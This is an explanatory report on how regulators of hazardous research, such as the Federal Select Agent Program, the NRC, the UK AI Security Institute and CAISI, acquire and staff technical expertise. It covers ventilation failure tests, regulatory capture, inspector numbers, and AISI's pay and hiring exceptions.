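# Building in-house technical expertise in regulators of research hazards

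## What a regulator of dangerous research has to know

A research hazard is a danger to people outside the laboratory that arises from doing research or from what the research produces. A pathogen can escape, a reactor can release radiation, and an AI model can help someone carry out a cyberattack. Governments have set up agencies to license, inspect or test such work, and those agencies need staff who understand it about as well as the people doing it. Most people with that understanding work for the organisations that the agencies oversee. Building in-house technical expertise means bringing some of them, or people like them, into the agency without giving up its independence.

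### The ventilation problem

An inspector visiting a high-containment laboratory has to judge, among other things, whether the ventilation would keep a pathogen inside. At biosafety level 3 (BSL-3), the second-highest of four levels, exhaust fans draw more air out of the room than supply fans push in. This keeps the room at a lower pressure than the corridor, so air moves inward through the gaps around the door. If the exhaust fan fails while the supply fan keeps running, the pressure rises and air can leave through the same gaps, carrying any airborne pathogens with it.

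The US Federal Select Agent Program's *Policy Statement* (2014) applies to laboratories that hold select agents, the pathogens and toxins on a federal list whose possession requires registration and inspection. Each laboratory must show that none of its air travels past the containment boundary when an exhaust fan fails, when the supply and exhaust fans lose power together, or when the power comes back. The last condition is included because fans that stopped together may not restart together.

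The Federal Select Agent Program's checklist for BSL-3 inspections covers all this in two lines, each with boxes for No, Yes and N/A. One line records whether the laboratory verified the system and documented the result before opening, and the other records whether it did so again after any major change or problem.

Honest answers on both lines can still mislead. The program's examples of a major change include obvious ones, such as replacing a fan, and less obvious ones, such as changing the logic of the building's automation software. A contractor who adjusts a fan's restart delay may consider it routine maintenance. The laboratory manager may agree, in which case the second line is marked N/A. The laboratory has to repeat the failure test only after a major change or problem. The yearly checks cover inward airflow, alarms, filters and motors, but not the failure test, so the report from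 before the laboratory opened may remain the only one for a long time.

Interpreting the test also takes judgement. Suppose the pressure gauge jumps above zero for two seconds as a backup fan takes over. Under the policy statement, such a brief, weak excursion is not necessarily a reversal. The laboratory may repeat the test while someone holds a smoke stick, or dry ice in a container of water, at the foot of the closed door and watches which way the vapour drifts. The anteroom counts as inside the containment envelope, so air that gets only that far has not escaped. Yet the checklist requires evidence that neither reversals nor "positive pressurization events" occurred. An inspector with only the two documents could struggle to decide whether to pass the room.

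Designers make these rooms more and more airtight because the controls then hold the pressure difference more easily. But the specialist Lovelace told Tradeline (2014), a publisher for planners of research buildings, that this tightness "wreaks havoc on the system" during failure tests and restarts. A momentary imbalance between the fans causes a pressure swing in a tight room because the air can't escape through cracks as it would in a leaky one. Another practitioner, Klengson, advised Tradeline's readers to seal the leaks anyway, since a leaky room has little chance of showing no reversal at all. Both can be right, and an inspector who knows this will closely examine the restart sequence in the newest and tightest buildings, which look safest on paper.

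Checklists are still useful. The Federal Select Agent Program's checklist for BSL-4, the highest biosafety level, lists failure tests one by one, including the switch to a redundant fan and the switch to backup power. Each of these items records something a practitioner knew. But even with a longer list, the inspector has to judge whether the test behind a tick was a good one, and the list omits any fault its writers did not think of. Inspectors therefore also need practitioner-level knowledge, the knowledge of someone who has done the regulated work, including the part that nobody writes down.

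### Doing the work and talking about it

How much of that knowledge an inspector needs depends on the task. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguished contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a technical field, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss the field fluently with its practitioners without being able to do the work. People who can do the work can generally discuss it too, so the interesting case is someone who can only discuss it.

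Collins was such a person, having spent years among the physicists building LIGO, a gravitational-wave detector. In 2000 he argued with its director, Barry Barish, over whether LIGO could build its 4-kilometre instruments with confidence before doing more research on noise in a 40-metre prototype. Collins and Evans (2015) reprint part of the transcript in *Expertise Revisited I*. Barish's argument looked decisive. The prototype could already detect a displacement of about 10⁻¹⁹ metres, he said, and arms a hundred times longer would provide the remaining hundredfold gain in sensitivity. No unknown source of noise could therefore prevent LIGO from working, and the rest was engineering.

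Collins asked whether the prototype had been "power-recycled" at the time, meaning run with an arrangement that feeds light back into the instrument to raise its power. It had not, and the large instruments would need to be. Barish answered "Of course" when asked whether some noise could depend on the configuration, but he classed it as technical noise, which meant boring hard work but did not threaten the principle.

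An inspector needs to be able to ask the same question, whether the lab tested its equipment in the configuration it intends to use. A ventilation report written before a new ducted safety cabinet was installed has the same weakness as Barish's prototype, and the Select Agent Program counts adding such a cabinet as a major change. So an inspector who is fluent in the subject can ask many of the right questions without hands-on skill.

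This expertise is hard to acquire, though. Collins passed as a gravitational-wave physicist in a blind test, in which judges compared written answers, but only after nearly a decade of immersion. Even then, the organisers barred mathematical questions and edited out differences of style. His challenge to Barish was well put, but it drew on the arguments of Bob Spero, a disaffected LIGO scientist who had pointed him to the issue.

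Reading a submission is the regulatory task that requires the least expertise. Collins and Evans hold that peer review and assessing grant applications would be impossible without interactional expertise, and a licence application or a safety case is a similar kind of document. Reading the published literature is not enough preparation. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of reading notes on the pair's book, includes the warning that knowledge from the literature alone may miss what matters to the field. Collins also cautions that a clear explanation can leave readers feeling they understand a science when they do not, and a well-written submission could easily have that effect on a reviewer.

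Questioning a scientist requires the deeper kind of interactional expertise, enough to ask a follow-up question when the first answer sounds final. Running a test requires contributory expertise, because, as Collins and Evans put it, "practice cannot be learned from conversation". A biosafety agency can partly avoid needing contributory expertise by having the laboratory run the test and sending someone to examine the results. Government bodies that test AI models need it because they run the experiments themselves.

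It is harder to say what kind of expertise is needed to spot an omission. The LIGO exchange is evidence that a fluent outsider can do it with help. But someone who has restarted a containment laboratory after a power cut remembers what went wrong, and will notice when a report does not mention it. For this reason alone, an agency probably wants at least a few people with contributory expertise, though it cannot have them for everything. Collins told Physics World that no expert can possess every technical skill that a large scientific collaboration needs. The same is true of an inspectorate, so its ventilation engineer will have to talk to its virologist.

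### When only insiders can judge

An agency without its own technical experts depends on the laboratories it oversees. Under the Select Agent Program's policy, someone with "experience and expertise with the HVAC system" (heating, ventilation and air conditioning) must perform the initial verification. The laboratory arranges the verification and supplies the documentation. If nobody at the agency has comparable experience, its approval provides little assurance beyond the contractor's signature.

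Hiring a second expert does not always settle the matter, because experts disagree. One objection to Collins and Evans, published in American Scientist, is that interactional expertise may be a good way to gain adequate knowledge but does not give an official a way to decide between contradictory claims about a hazard. An official in that position may rely on reputation or a confident manner, and the organisation under inspection will often have both.

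An agency's own experts need checking too, but only people with similar knowledge can do it, and secrecy can prevent them. A US executive order of June 2026 set up a classified test of the hacking abilities of AI models, and gave the director of the National Security Agency authority both to set the standard and to decide which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises the objection that no outside party with the relevant expertise could catch an error.

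A regulator that depends on insiders risks regulatory capture, in which it serves the interests of those it oversees instead of the public's. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire their regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Staff also move in both directions between regulators and the organisations they oversee, a pattern known as the revolving door. This can bring practitioners' knowledge into the agency, but it can also give officials a reason to please a future employer. Studies disagree on whether it makes regulators lenient.

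Regulators can be captured without bribes or job offers. Imagine an inspector who worked in BSL-3 laboratories for ten years before joining the agency. She trained with the people she now inspects, reads what they read, and shares their sense of which irregularities are normal. When a laboratory manager tells her that a two-second pressure excursion is nothing to worry about, she agrees, because she would have said the same in his place. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this cultural capture. She may well be right, but an agency with no second expert cannot tell whether her judgement comes from expertise or from a shared habit of overlooking something.

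### Agencies with powers and agencies without

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants and research reactors. It can fine licence holders and suspend or revoke their licences.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program under two 2002 statutes. The program grades violations as low, moderate or serious. According to its *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions*, some findings may lead to an immediate stop to a laboratory's work, but the program has had trouble keeping enough trained inspectors to make those findings.

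The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), set up in 2023, is a research body inside the government that tests advanced AI models. It "is not a regulator", according to the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), and it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests advanced models through voluntary agreements with their developers. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and it still works with companies mainly through voluntary agreements.

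AISI and CAISI are included with the two regulators because they do the technical half of a regulator's job and face the same staffing problem. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, written under AISI's original name, justifies the institute on the grounds that governments must understand AI better before they can regulate it effectively.

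Expert findings can be influential even without legal force. In November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned a parliamentary committee that AI might outpace human control. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported his warning alongside AISI's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations".

There is disagreement over whether AISI should get powers. When asked in July 2025 (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025) and again that October (also on Parallel Parliament), ministers answered that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues against making AISI a regulator because that would threaten its standing as a trusted, independent technical body. The Ada Lovelace Institute,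 a research group, wants a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models and set conditions on their release. It argues that AISI has built world-class technical capacity that remains disconnected from regulatory action, as summarised in MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

The lack of powers does not protect these bodies from capture and may expose them to a version of it. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI relies on the goodwill of frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models. A tester who needs a company's consent to see its next model has a reason to be tactful about the current one. This is an inference from the incentives, not evidence that AISI has softened a finding.

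Concerns about CAISI have involved politics as well as industry. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported that the centre had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that officials might alter or mute its findings in deference to the technology companies. Others thought that closeness to the president might bring it prominence and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

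### Where the knowledge can come from

An agency can hire people who have done the work, or borrow them through advisory panels or secondments, which are temporary loans of staff from other organisations with a right to return. It can also station its own staff where the work happens, as the NRC does with resident inspectors, who are based permanently at the site they inspect. Pay is an obstacle to hiring, though perhaps not a decisive one, since Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with drawing top technical talent into government on salaries below the private sector's.

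Each route carries some risk of capture because it depends on closeness to the organisations under oversight, and an inspector in regular contact with a laboratory may come to see things as its staff do. Without that contact, however, a former practitioner's knowledge goes out of date. Collins and Evans suggest, while noting that the idea needs testing, that a person's command of a field's language also withers or becomes distorted without regular contact with those who practise it. In AI, where the Commons committee wants government to "constantly refresh" its capabilities, that could happen within a year or two.

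## Deciding what the agency must know for itself

Before an agency hires anyone, it has to work out which judgements it must make and what skill each one requires. It then has to determine whether it can buy that skill or delegate the judgement, or whether it must keep the skill on its own staff. Buying means paying a contractor who answers to the agency. Delegating means relying on another organisation, often the laboratory under inspection, to do the work and report the result.

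The table applies this to seven judgements the Federal Select Agent Program must make. The sorting is an illustration and does not come from the program.

| Judgement | Skill needed | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Will the room keep its air in when a fan fails? | Containment engineering | The laboratory runs the test, but the agency needs an engineer to judge it |
| Does a procedure for killing a pathogen really kill it? | Bench microbiology | The laboratory validates the procedure, but the agency needs a microbiologist to judge the validation |
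| Does the safety plan suit this pathogen and these experiments? | Experience of similar work | Agency staff, with outside advice on rare pathogens |
| Do the locks, access logs and inventory meet the rules? | Security and record-keeping | Contractors, or generalists with a checklist |
| May this person handle select agents? | Searching criminal and other records | The FBI |
| Which laboratories need the most attention? | Knowledge of how accidents happen | Agency staff |
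| Is a fault serious enough to stop work? | Science and law together | Agency staff only |

Checking people's records is the easiest of these tasks to hand over, because the law lists the grounds for refusing access and the FBI already has the records. In 2024 the FBI identified 18 people whom the Federal Select Agent Program then barred. Stopping work is the hardest to hand over, because a contractor has no authority to close a laboratory and may hope to work for that laboratory the next year. Most of the difficulty is with the remaining tasks, which someone else can do but the agency has to judge whether they did them well.

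CDC's *Division of Select Agents and Toxins*, which summarises a 2015 internal review at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), suggests a practical way to start. The reviewers wanted CDC to separate the checklist items an inspector can settle by measuring or counting from those that take qualitative judgement, and to focus extra training on the latter.

### The intelligent customer

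In UK nuclear safety, an "intelligent customer" is an organisation that keeps control of the work it contracts out. It knows what it needs and why, and can write the specification, supervise the contractor and judge the result. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which licenses British nuclear sites, expects this of site operators. In 1998 safety regulators audited Dounreay, a nuclear research site in the north of Scotland, and concluded that its operator had weakened its own technical base and come to depend too much on contractors.

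The British expectation applies to operators, but a regulator that buys advice is also a customer. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety requirements allow a regulator to seek outside advice, but the regulator remains responsible for the decision and must keep enough core competence to make an informed one.

Suppose a biosafety agency hires a contractor to check a laboratory's ventilation. Without an engineer on staff, the agency might write "verify the HVAC system" in the contract and get back a signed form. Specifying the failure test, including how often to log the pressure at the door and when to repeat the run with smoke, takes someone who knows how these systems fail. One such person can direct many contractors, so this approach suits a small agency.

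A regulator needs the same ability when it delegates inspections. Registered laboratories have to inspect themselves, and federal inspectors check that they do it properly. For *Entities Generally Met Federal Select Agent Program Internal Inspection Requirements*, the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) surveyed 24 CDC inspectors. Nearly all reported that unclear requirements or insufficient training made it harder for them to oversee these internal inspections or for laboratories to conduct them. The sample was not random, but it was large relative to the staff, which had 51 inspector posts in 2017.

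Dutch regulators assess laboratories' biosafety officers more than the work itself. They review the credentials of an officer at each laboratory and accredit those who qualify, according to *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. The accreditation covers work with genetically modified organisms, does not expire, and requires no further training for officers who stay active. The regulators still need to know enough to recognize a competent officer, and they could easily fail to notice when an officer's knowledge becomes outdated.

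### Two agencies, one program

The same GAO report, which is mainly about the Select Agent Program, describes what happened when nobody planned staffing for the whole program. By law, CDC oversees pathogens that threaten people, and the Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) oversees those that threaten animals or plants. Both agencies oversee pathogens that fall into both categories, such as the anthrax bacterium. CDC handled the registration of 238 of the 276 laboratories and had a budget of about $21 million for the work, compared with $5.5 million at APHIS.

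Each agency worked out its staffing separately. CDC wrote a workforce plan in 2016, and by August 2017 it had 51 inspector posts, seven of them vacant. APHIS had 11, up from seven in 2015. APHIS relied on CDC for much of its training, but CDC's training strategy did not specifically address APHIS inspectors' needs.

The inspectors were well qualified on the whole. Many at CDC had doctorates in microbiology or related fields, many at APHIS had doctorates in veterinary medicine, and most of the laboratory representatives GAO interviewed thought they had the right expertise. Engineering was a weak point. APHIS was short of staff, so it sent its security specialist to inspect ventilation systems as well. His security expertise may not have prepared him to judge whether a room would hold its air during a restart, and the program's two-line checklist would not have helped him much. APHIS hired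 a facilities specialist in August 2017, two months before GAO published its report.

Workload caused other problems. CDC capped its inspectors' travel at 40% of their time, but APHIS had no cap, and its inspectors generally travelled for 50% to 75% of theirs. In 2016 CDC took from 4 to 224 business days to issue an inspection report, and about 27% of reports missed the 30-day target. A late report can delay the repair of a fault. Laboratories could also wait a long time for approval of changes to their registrations, and one told GAO that it had lost a grant after waiting more than a year.

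Both agencies also own laboratories that the program regulates. In 2012 they agreed that APHIS would lead inspections of CDC's laboratories, and in March 2015 they amended the agreement so that CDC would lead inspections of all the Agriculture Department's laboratories. APHIS still led at least three inspections of department laboratories after that, including one of a laboratory it owned. Its officials told GAO that they had overlooked the amendment.

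Following the agreement exactly would not have solved the problem. Some APHIS inspectors said they lacked the knowledge for parts of an inspection and depended on CDC inspectors to fill the gaps. At a CDC laboratory, this meant that CDC staff were helping to judge their own agency, even though swapping the team leaders made the inspection look independent. Consulting CDC's laboratory scientists about unfamiliar equipment raised the same difficulty, and program officials said they tried to limit these consultations.

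GAO made 11 recommendations, including a joint workforce plan that would assess staffing and training across both agencies.

### What has changed since 2017

GAO has closed all 11 recommendations as implemented. The two agencies now check before each inspection that the lead agency is not inspecting its own laboratory. APHIS has put in writing that its program director reports directly to the agency's top office. An outside review, finished in March 2019, made eight more recommendations about independence, and the program had acted on several of them by September 2020. The program also now has joint training, with 12 courses for new inspectors and six for experienced ones.

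The program departed slightly from what GAO had asked on two points. Instead of a joint workforce plan, it produced separate assessments of training needs and of the workforce. The workforce assessment, completed by October 2019, focused mainly on inspections. GAO had also wanted the program to identify which laboratory activities carry the highest risk, but it scores whole laboratories instead, on factors such as their size, select agents and compliance record. A compliance record depends on what earlier inspectors were able to see. If no competent person has ever examined a laboratory's ventilation, its score may look good and the laboratory may get less attention.

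The Federal Select Agent Program has become much more punctual in issuing inspection reports. It says all 197 reports issued in 2024 met the 30-day target. In 2025 it issued 164, of which 88% were on time. The program reported that 19 of the 20 late ones followed the government shutdown, which limited its operations from 1 October to 12 November. Adjusting for reports that crossed from one year into the next gives about 169 inspections in 2025, compared with 196 in 2024. The shutdown lasted for 12% of the year, so it could explain most of this 14% drop.

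The program's 2025 summary does not give the number of inspectors, so it is hard to tell how that year's federal job cuts affected them. CDC's union told Axios that the agency as a whole had lost about 3,000 employees (*CDC cuts put injury tracking and prevention in limbo*, 2025). Scientific American's *CDC Cuts Threaten Public Health Nationwide, Fired Employees Say* (2025) put the loss at a quarter of the staff by October, when a judge temporarily halted some of the layoffs. Deep cuts to the inspectors might have made reports late outside the shutdown, but only one was late, by a day. This is weak evidence, because a smaller staff could also be punctual if it did fewer inspections. The program expects its punctuality to return to normal in 2026. The best guide to its size is still GAO's count of 62 posts, which dates from 2017.

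### How many inspectors, and of what kind

The Federal Select Agent Program's inspection rules make it possible to estimate how many inspectors it needs. The program inspects BSL-4 laboratories and those registered with APHIS every year, according to its *FSAP Inspection Overview*. GAO described the policy for other laboratories as a renewal inspection every three years with at least one visit in between. For the 230 laboratories in the program in 2024, these rules require about 168 inspections a year, assuming that none of the eight BSL-4 laboratories is registered with APHIS. New laboratories, new rooms and compliance problems account for any inspections beyond that. The program carried out about 169 inspections in 2025, close to this minimum.

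According to CDC's *Select Agents and Toxins*, an inspection usually takes about three days, which was also the average in 2015 (Federal Select Agent Program, 2016).

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Registered laboratories | 230 | Federal Select Agent Program, 2024 |
| Laboratories with BSL-3 rooms | 181 | Federal Select Agent Program, 2024 |
| Inspections a year | 196 | Federal Select Agent Program, 2024 |
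| Days on site | 3 | CDC |
| Travel days per trip | 2 | Assumption |
| Working days a year | 220 | Assumption |
| Share of working days spent away | 30% | Assumption, from the low end of the range in GAO |
| Team at a high-containment laboratory | 2 scientists, 1 security specialist, 1 engineer | Assumption |
| Team at other laboratories | The same, without the engineer | Assumption |
| Share of inspections at high-containment laboratories | 181 ÷ 230 | Assumption that visits are evenly spread |

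The number of inspectors needed in each specialty is

inspections × specialists per team × days away per trip ÷ days each inspector can be away.

Each trip takes five days, and each inspector can be away for 66 days a year. Sending two scientists on each of the 196 inspections therefore takes 196 × 2 × 5 ÷ 66, or about 30 scientists. Sending one security specialist on each inspection takes 15 specialists. About 154 of the inspections are at high-containment laboratories, and sending an engineer to each of those takes 12 engineers, which brings the total to 57 people.

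This is close to the 62 posts in 2017. It also gives each inspector 13 trips a year, which fits CDC's description of about one a month. Some of the agreement is luck, because the team size is a guess. GAO reported teams ranging from one or two people up to ten, and adding one person to every team would require 15 more inspectors. A better calculation would vary team size by laboratory, perhaps using the complexity scores the program already gives for size, work with animals and large-scale growth of pathogens. It would also allow for remote inspections, which save travel.

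The inspectors' remaining time has to cover reports, training and changes to registrations (the program approved 960 changes in 2024), which leaves little time for an emergency. Officials told GAO in 2017 that even with their new recruits, they might struggle to respond to a major incident while keeping up with the year's inspections.

The mix of specialists matters at least as much as the total. An agency with 57 microbiologists would have enough staff but nobody qualified to judge a restart test. The number of engineers needed depends mainly on how often one has to visit each laboratory. If an engineer visited each BSL-3 laboratory only once every three years, five would be enough instead of 12. That might be acceptable, since failure tests are rare, but someone on the other visits would have to be able to recognise a major change that the laboratory had not recognised itself.

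APHIS has less flexibility. In 2024 it did 24 inspections alone and 53 jointly with CDC. If each agency sends one scientist to a joint inspection and CDC provides the engineer and the security specialist, APHIS needs about eight scientists, two security specialists and one or two engineers, roughly the 11 posts it had in 2017. If it has only one engineer, it has none when that person is ill or resigns. It could borrow one from CDC, but that would bring back the old conflict of interest when the laboratory being inspected belongs to CDC.

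### Pirbright and the 737 MAX

In August 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped from the Pirbright site in Surrey, England, and infected cattle on nearby farms. Investigators from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, concluded that it had probably leaked from damaged drains. Pirbright had some of the world's leading experts on the virus, but preventing this leak required expertise in drainage.

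Defra, the environment and agriculture ministry, licensed and inspected work with animal pathogens at the time and was also a major customer for Pirbright's research. HSE, which already oversaw laboratories working with human pathogens, took over the inspections in 2008 and the licensing in 2015. British officials and laboratory representatives told GAO that this had strengthened the oversight of animal pathogens and given laboratories a single agency to deal with. These sources are not neutral, but the change put both kinds of inspection under one employer that runs none of the laboratories it inspects. The United States still divides the work between CDC and APHIS.

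The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegated much more. It authorises aircraft manufacturers' employees to certify parts of a design on its behalf, and Boeing's employees did much of this work for the 737 MAX. The aircraft's new MCAS software could push the nose down in response to a single sensor. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail further. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

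The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from US and foreign aviation authorities, reported in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to assess independently whether Boeing's proposed certification work was adequate. The panel wanted the FAA office overseeing Boeing to have enough experienced engineers that staffing would not limit which work it kept for itself. In 2020 the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that the FAA's flight-test staff had known about the change to MCAS, but key certification engineers had not.

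More engineers might not have been enough, because two of Boeing's technical pilots deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training requirements about MCAS, as Boeing admitted in 2021. Still, an agency that has delegated a judgement needs someone who will ask whether the design has changed since the agency last looked at it.

### Signs of a badly drawn list

One sign that an agency lacks technical expertise is that its inspectors spend their time on whatever is easiest to check. APHIS officials told GAO that it was much easier to confirm that a door had a lock than that a laboratory was carrying out its procedures safely. Inspectors counted vials, and laboratory representatives complained of long reviews of records to confirm that a "Rob" in one matched a "Robert" in another. Laboratories reported no thefts from 2003 to 2017. But in 2015 the Defense Department discovered that one of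 its laboratories had been mistakenly sending live anthrax bacteria to nearly 200 other laboratories over 12 years.

Some experts told GAO that the program had put too little emphasis on verifying that procedures worked, and that this may have contributed to such incidents. The program considered laboratories responsible for validating their procedures. An agency can reasonably delegate that work if someone on its staff can tell a sound validation from a poor one. New rules in January 2017 added requirements for validating the procedures that kill pathogens. In the program's defence, Congress had created it in response to terrorism, and the lack of thefts may mean that the security checks were working.

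Another sign that the agency has not settled what it needs its inspectors to judge is that the requirements seem to change with the inspector. Several laboratory representatives told GAO that some inspectors had insisted on what they considered best practice when neither the regulations nor the checklists called for it. A specialist may do this out of habit, and someone working outside their specialty may do it to be safe.

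Late reports are a less useful sign. They show that an agency has too few people for the work, but the program could clear its backlog without adding engineers.

Inspection findings could be more revealing. CDC's inspectors recorded 8,111 instances of possible noncompliance in 500 inspections from 2013 to 2015, according to HHS OIG's *CDC Generally Met Its Inspection Goals for the Federal Select Agent Program* (2017). An agency with such records could sort them by the specialties on each inspection team. If ventilation faults turn up mostly in inspections that include an engineer, teams without one are probably missing some.

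## Hiring people who have done the work

Once an agency knows which judgements it must make itself, it has to find people who can make them. This was especially hard for AISI because, when it opened in 2023, few people had built or attacked advanced AI models, and most of those who had were working for frontier labs.

The AI Security Institute hired some of its senior staff from AI labs. Geoffrey Irving, who became its chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind and had earlier worked at OpenAI. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer until September 2026, had led OpenAI's governance team. Others came from outside the labs. The institute's *About* page lists its interim director as Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American, joined after studying at Harvard and leads the red team, which attacks AI models to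 find their weaknesses.

AISI has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts the whole workforce at roughly 100, but *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, an undated job advertisement published under AISI's original name, the AI Safety Institute, puts it at around 250. The newspaper was probably counting only the technical staff.

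To recruit these people, AISI had to deal with low pay, slow hiring, a law requiring open competition, and rules on nationality and security vetting.

### Pay

A civil servant's salary normally depends on grade, and the grades were not designed for AI researchers. The AI Security Institute splits the salary of its technical staff into a base and a "technical talent allowance". Its *Expression of Interest*, an advertisement for researchers who want to work on controlling AI agents, gives the full pay scale.

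| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

The allowance is part of monthly pay but does not count towards the pension. The government contributes 28.97% of base salary, or about £21,600 a year at level 7. If the full £145,000 counted, it would contribute about £42,000.

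The advertisement for a deputy director, a senior management post, offered between £81,000 and £117,800. A level 7 researcher's base salary is below that range, but the allowance brings the researcher's pay to £27,200 above the top of it, so a specialist can earn more than a senior manager without moving into management.

This is still very little by industry standards. The New York Times also reported that staff below the senior leadership can earn at most £145,000 (about $195,000), and that many of them had given up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Someone who gave up $2 million a year would earn at most about a tenth as much.

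AISI could probably afford to pay its best people more than the ceiling allows. If it paid 100 technical staff the level 7 rate, their salaries and pensions would cost about £16.7 million, a quarter of its annual funding, though computing and research grants take up part of the rest. The ceiling more likely reflects what ministers and other civil servants would accept than a shortage of money, but that is a guess.

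AISI competes for staff with other things, such as access to models before their release, freedom to publish, and influence. Within days of arriving, Irving was advising on the wording of the Seoul Commitments, the voluntary safety promises that AI companies made at a summit in May 2024. He describes this in *Reflections on AISI*, which he wrote as he prepared to leave, and calls AISI his favourite job to date.

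Low pay also affects who applies. People who accept a tenth of their market value probably care about the risks of AI, and they may be harder for a company to win over. But they may also think alike. Irving praised AISI as the first organisation he had worked in that was "so uniformly filled" with people who take AI seriously. That is good for morale, but a staff that agrees about which dangers matter could overlook others, just as an inspector can miss the same hazards as the laboratory.

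### Open competition and speed

The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires the civil service to appoint people on merit after a fair and open competition, which makes it hard for a minister or an official to give a job to a friend. The department advertises the job and its criteria, then judges every applicant against them. If it uses a criterion that it didn't advertise, auditors from the Civil Service Commission, which enforces the rule, record a breach.

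Hiring at a regulator also takes time, and AI companies hire fast. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) puts the normal time in this field from application to first day at work at one week. A candidate with several offers is unlikely to wait months for the regulator's when it pays the least.

Section 12 of the Act lets the Commission exempt appointments from open competition when the needs of the civil service justify it. The Commission has defined ten kinds of exception, and AISI has relied on the exception for temporary appointments. According to a review by the Civil Service Commission (2024), departments can generally use exceptions on their own authority for up to two years, but only below a certain grade and salary. The Commission must approve every appointment in advance at or above the minimum salary for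 Pay Band 2 of the senior civil service.

That threshold is meant for senior officials. AISI's allowance solved part of its pay problem but pushed ordinary research engineers over the threshold, which created more paperwork for AISI.

AISI raised the problem with the Commission in 2024, and together they piloted "class approvals". A class approval lets a department get permission for a fixed number of appointments of a particular type before it has found the people, whereas with an ordinary exception it finds a person and then asks permission to appoint them. To get a class approval, the department makes a case to the Commission that the work is urgent and that nobody elsewhere in government has the skills. Once the Commission approves, the department can make an offer as soon as it finds someone suitable.

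The Commission's conditions restrict the kinds of role AISI can fill and require both technical and behavioural interviews for candidates. AISI has to report each appointment, and the Commission publishes the names every six months. After monitoring the early hires, the Commission raised the number of hires AISI could make, and it has since offered class approvals to other organisations.

The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 people with temporary 24-month appointments at AISI, which the department reported between April and October 2025. They included research and software engineers, the heads of testing and alignment (research on making AI systems behave as intended), and the chief information security officer. The actual number may be higher because the list omits anyone whose name the government keeps confidential.

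Class approvals probably save time more than they change the outcome. The Civil Service Commission considered 126 individual requests to appoint someone by exception at this level of pay or seniority, according to its annual report for 2024–25. It approved 114 as submitted and the other 12 in part. Without a class approval, AISI would probably still have had most of its people approved, but some of them might have taken other jobs while they waited.

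### Testing candidates without a competition

Open competition gives some assurance that a recruit is the best person available. An agency that hires under an exception to open competition needs other evidence of merit, because it may end up choosing from its own staff's acquaintances if no one else hears of the vacancy.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) relies on tests to hire technical staff. According to its *Careers* page, applicants send a CV and a short statement, then take one or two skills assessments, such as a technical interview or a take-home coding test. They then have two to four interviews, including one with the leadership. AISI adapts the process to the role and the candidate, and doesn't require answers in the set formats that civil service interviewers often use. The process is unlikely to fit into a week, especially as recruits also need a criminal record check and basic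 security screening before they start.

A department with no AI researchers cannot tell a strong answer on a coding test from a plausible one, so the first few hires matter a great deal. Irving and others like him could judge later candidates, but they could also unintentionally favour people trained in the same places and interested in the same problems. A panel member from another background, such as an academic or an intelligence officer, might reduce this bias.

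The number of civil servants appointed by exception, without a competition, also attracted political and public attention in summer 2024, soon after a change of government. AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, said in its *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request that it had made 13 such appointments in July and three in August. It called this typical and explained that many of its recent exceptions were technical staff for AISI.

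The Commission then reviewed appointments by exception across government. It found fewer appointments than usual for a period of that length. It was largely satisfied, but some departments had not properly justified using an exception or the length of the appointment. It asked departments to check more thoroughly for conflicts of interest and to plan who would take over when an appointment ended. According to the Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions* page, a later follow-up found that about half of organisations had fully adopted the recommendations and the rest had adopted them in part.

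Both requests matter more for AISI than for most employers, because its recruits often come from companies whose products they will test, and many are hired on contracts that last only two years.

### Nationality and vetting

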